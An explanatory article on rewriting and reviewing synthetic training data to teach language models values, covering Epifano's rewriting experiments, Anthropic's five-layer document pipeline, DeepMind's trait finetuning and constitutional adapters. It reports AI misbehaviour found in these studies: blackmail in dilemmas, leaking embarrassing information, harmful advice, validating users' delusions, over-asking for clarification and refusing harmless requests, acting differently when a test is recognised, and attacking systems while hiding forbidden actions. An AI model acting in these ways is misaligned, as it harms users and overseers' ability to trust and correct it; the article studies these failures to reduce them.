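Deletion shrinks the dataset, so it lowers the share of bad examples by less than rewriting does. This can explain at most part of rewriting's advantage, because deleting half of the bad examples left a smaller share of them than rewriting a quarter did, yet the model gave more misaligned answers after deletion. Adding good answers to new medical questions recovered about half of the advantage. The rest may come from correcting the same questions that had bad answers, although the remaining gap was statistically significant in only one of two sets of training runs.

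Rewording alone didn't seem to help. When Gemini paraphrased a tenth of the bad answers without correcting them, the rate was 29.6%, slightly above the rate for the original data. Rewriting the quarter that a judge model rated most harmful lowered the rate by 3.5 points more than rewriting a random quarter did, which supports concentrating revision on the worst drafts.

One result fits less well with the idea that moral reasoning is what matters. On prompts unrelated to the bad advice, Epifano told the rewriter to model a careful, harm-avoiding assistant, and this had no measurable benefit over a neutral instruction to write a good answer. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because an assistant can be careful without explaining its reasons.

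Epifano's bad examples were harmful, while the dilemmas that Anthropic kept already showed good behaviour. Together, the two studies suggest that rewriting can help both when an answer is wrong and when it is acceptable but shallow. Epifano's rewriter and trained model came from different developers, so that study's result doesn't depend on a model learning from its own family's writing.

### The five-layer document pipeline

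Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and stories about well-behaved AI. These resemble the text that a model reads in its first stage of training. The aim was to change what the model expects an AI to be like before it learns to hold conversations. The pipeline has five layers:

1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document.
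2. It divides each type into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. This produces several thousand.
3. It drafts documents for each subtype, often several in one session so that it can make them different from each other.
4. A new instance of Claude reviews each document against the constitution and rewrites it.
5. Claude scores each document for consistency with the constitution, and the researchers use the score as a filter.

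This is a single pass in which each document gets one review and at most one rewrite. The layer 5 score is used only to decide whether to keep the document, so one that fails is not sent back to the writer.

The layer 4 prompt tells the reviewer to list the document's problems and then write a better version, or copy the document unchanged if it is already good. The reviewer should look closely at claims about real people, places and events, which a model could easily have made up. It shouldn't object that a document covers only a small part of the constitution. The prompt also mentions that a later step will remove documents that still don't match the constitution, so the reviewer should improve even a bad draft as much as it can.

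With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The advice experiments used a different measure and starting point, so the two results aren't comparable. In smaller-scale tests, the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't report what happened without layer 4 or layer 5, so these results are evidence for the documents as a whole but little evidence about the review. They also didn't report the pass mark or the share of documents that failed it.

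The same applies to *Model Spec Midtraining*, in which Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a statement of intended behaviour and then on example conversations. The combination cut one model's rate of harmful behaviour in similar dilemmas from 68% to 5%. Their experiments varied the statement and the amount of training, but didn't compare reviewed documents with unreviewed ones.

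### Patterns that a review of single items misses

Google DeepMind has adapted Anthropic's method. In *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, its researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write conversations that show traits they wanted Gemini 3 Flash to have. It also critiqued the prompts, refined each answer once in a separate session, and filtered out poor results. Training on the conversations improved behaviour on four kinds of safety test, by amounts the researchers describe as mild to significant. They recommend that developers on a budget save their best model for critique and rewriting, but they give no figures for how much the rewrite contributed.

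To teach the model when to take the initiative, they at first generated conversations in which it asked the user to clarify a vague request. The trained model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?", since a model can learn to always ask from a dataset in which asking is always right. Reviewing the examples individually would not have caught this problem, because each one was reasonable.

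Google DeepMind now checks whole batches of training conversations for recurring patterns. A model lists the patterns it finds across many conversations, a second step merges the lists, and a third counts how often each pattern appears in a larger sample. One common pattern was an opening sentence that validated the user's feelings. When the researchers removed the examples that contained it and trained again, the model's use of such openings fell from 26% to 20%. They had suspected that these openings were connected to the model's tendency to confirm users' delusions, but that tendency didn't change. So a pattern can pass from the data to the model without affecting the test scores.

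Anthropic's drafting instructions ban seven common names, including Chen, Johnson and Sarah, because the model used them too often. A reviewer that sees only one story can't tell that a name is overused.

### How far the results carry over

The advice experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which is now several generations old. It was chosen partly because Anthropic had finished the first stage of its training before publishing the dilemmas, so it couldn't have read about them. Newer models write better first drafts, and Kutasov and colleagues expect that these models could draft and improve a prompt in one step, and perhaps write and rewrite a response in one step too. The drop from 19% to 1% may therefore overstate how much a separate rewrite would help today.

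Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) later used a shorter process of this kind in *Constitutional adapters*. Claude Opus 5 drafted a response, rewrote the prompt, and then wrote a new response with the relevant part of the constitution in view. It also scored the finished documents for a final filter. The researchers made a second dataset in almost the same way, but replaced the constitution with a handbook on careful work that didn't cover values. They trained small add-ons for open models on each dataset and tested them mainly on Qwen3.5 4B.

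Add-ons trained on the constitution data made the model harder to trick into answering harmful requests, while those trained on the handbook data made it easier. Since the two pipelines were nearly identical, this difference came from the content of the standard, not from drafting, rewriting and scoring alone. In dilemmas similar to Anthropic's, the constitution add-ons almost completely stopped the model from leaking embarrassing information. The main version of the method, which subtracts the effect of the handbook data, also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. A reviewer that checks only for harm would probably miss this increase.

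This experiment also addresses a weakness of the original, in which Sonnet 4 wrote the advice data, reviewed it and was then trained on it. Using related models for these steps risks shared mistakes and hidden traits. Text from Opus 5 also improved models from other developers, so the benefit doesn't seem to require the writer and the trained model to be related. However, Claude models graded the results, and the effects in three other model families were somewhat smaller and less consistent.

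All of these tests cover a limited set of situations, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested. Anthropic has used these training methods in every production model since then. Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take.

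The advice data could still be an exception, since it improved behaviour in situations quite unlike the training examples. But Lindsey's assessment is more recent and draws on experience with newer models in actual use. A developer who rewrites data to teach values should expect the effect to be narrow until tests in very different situations, including long tasks with real tools, suggest otherwise.
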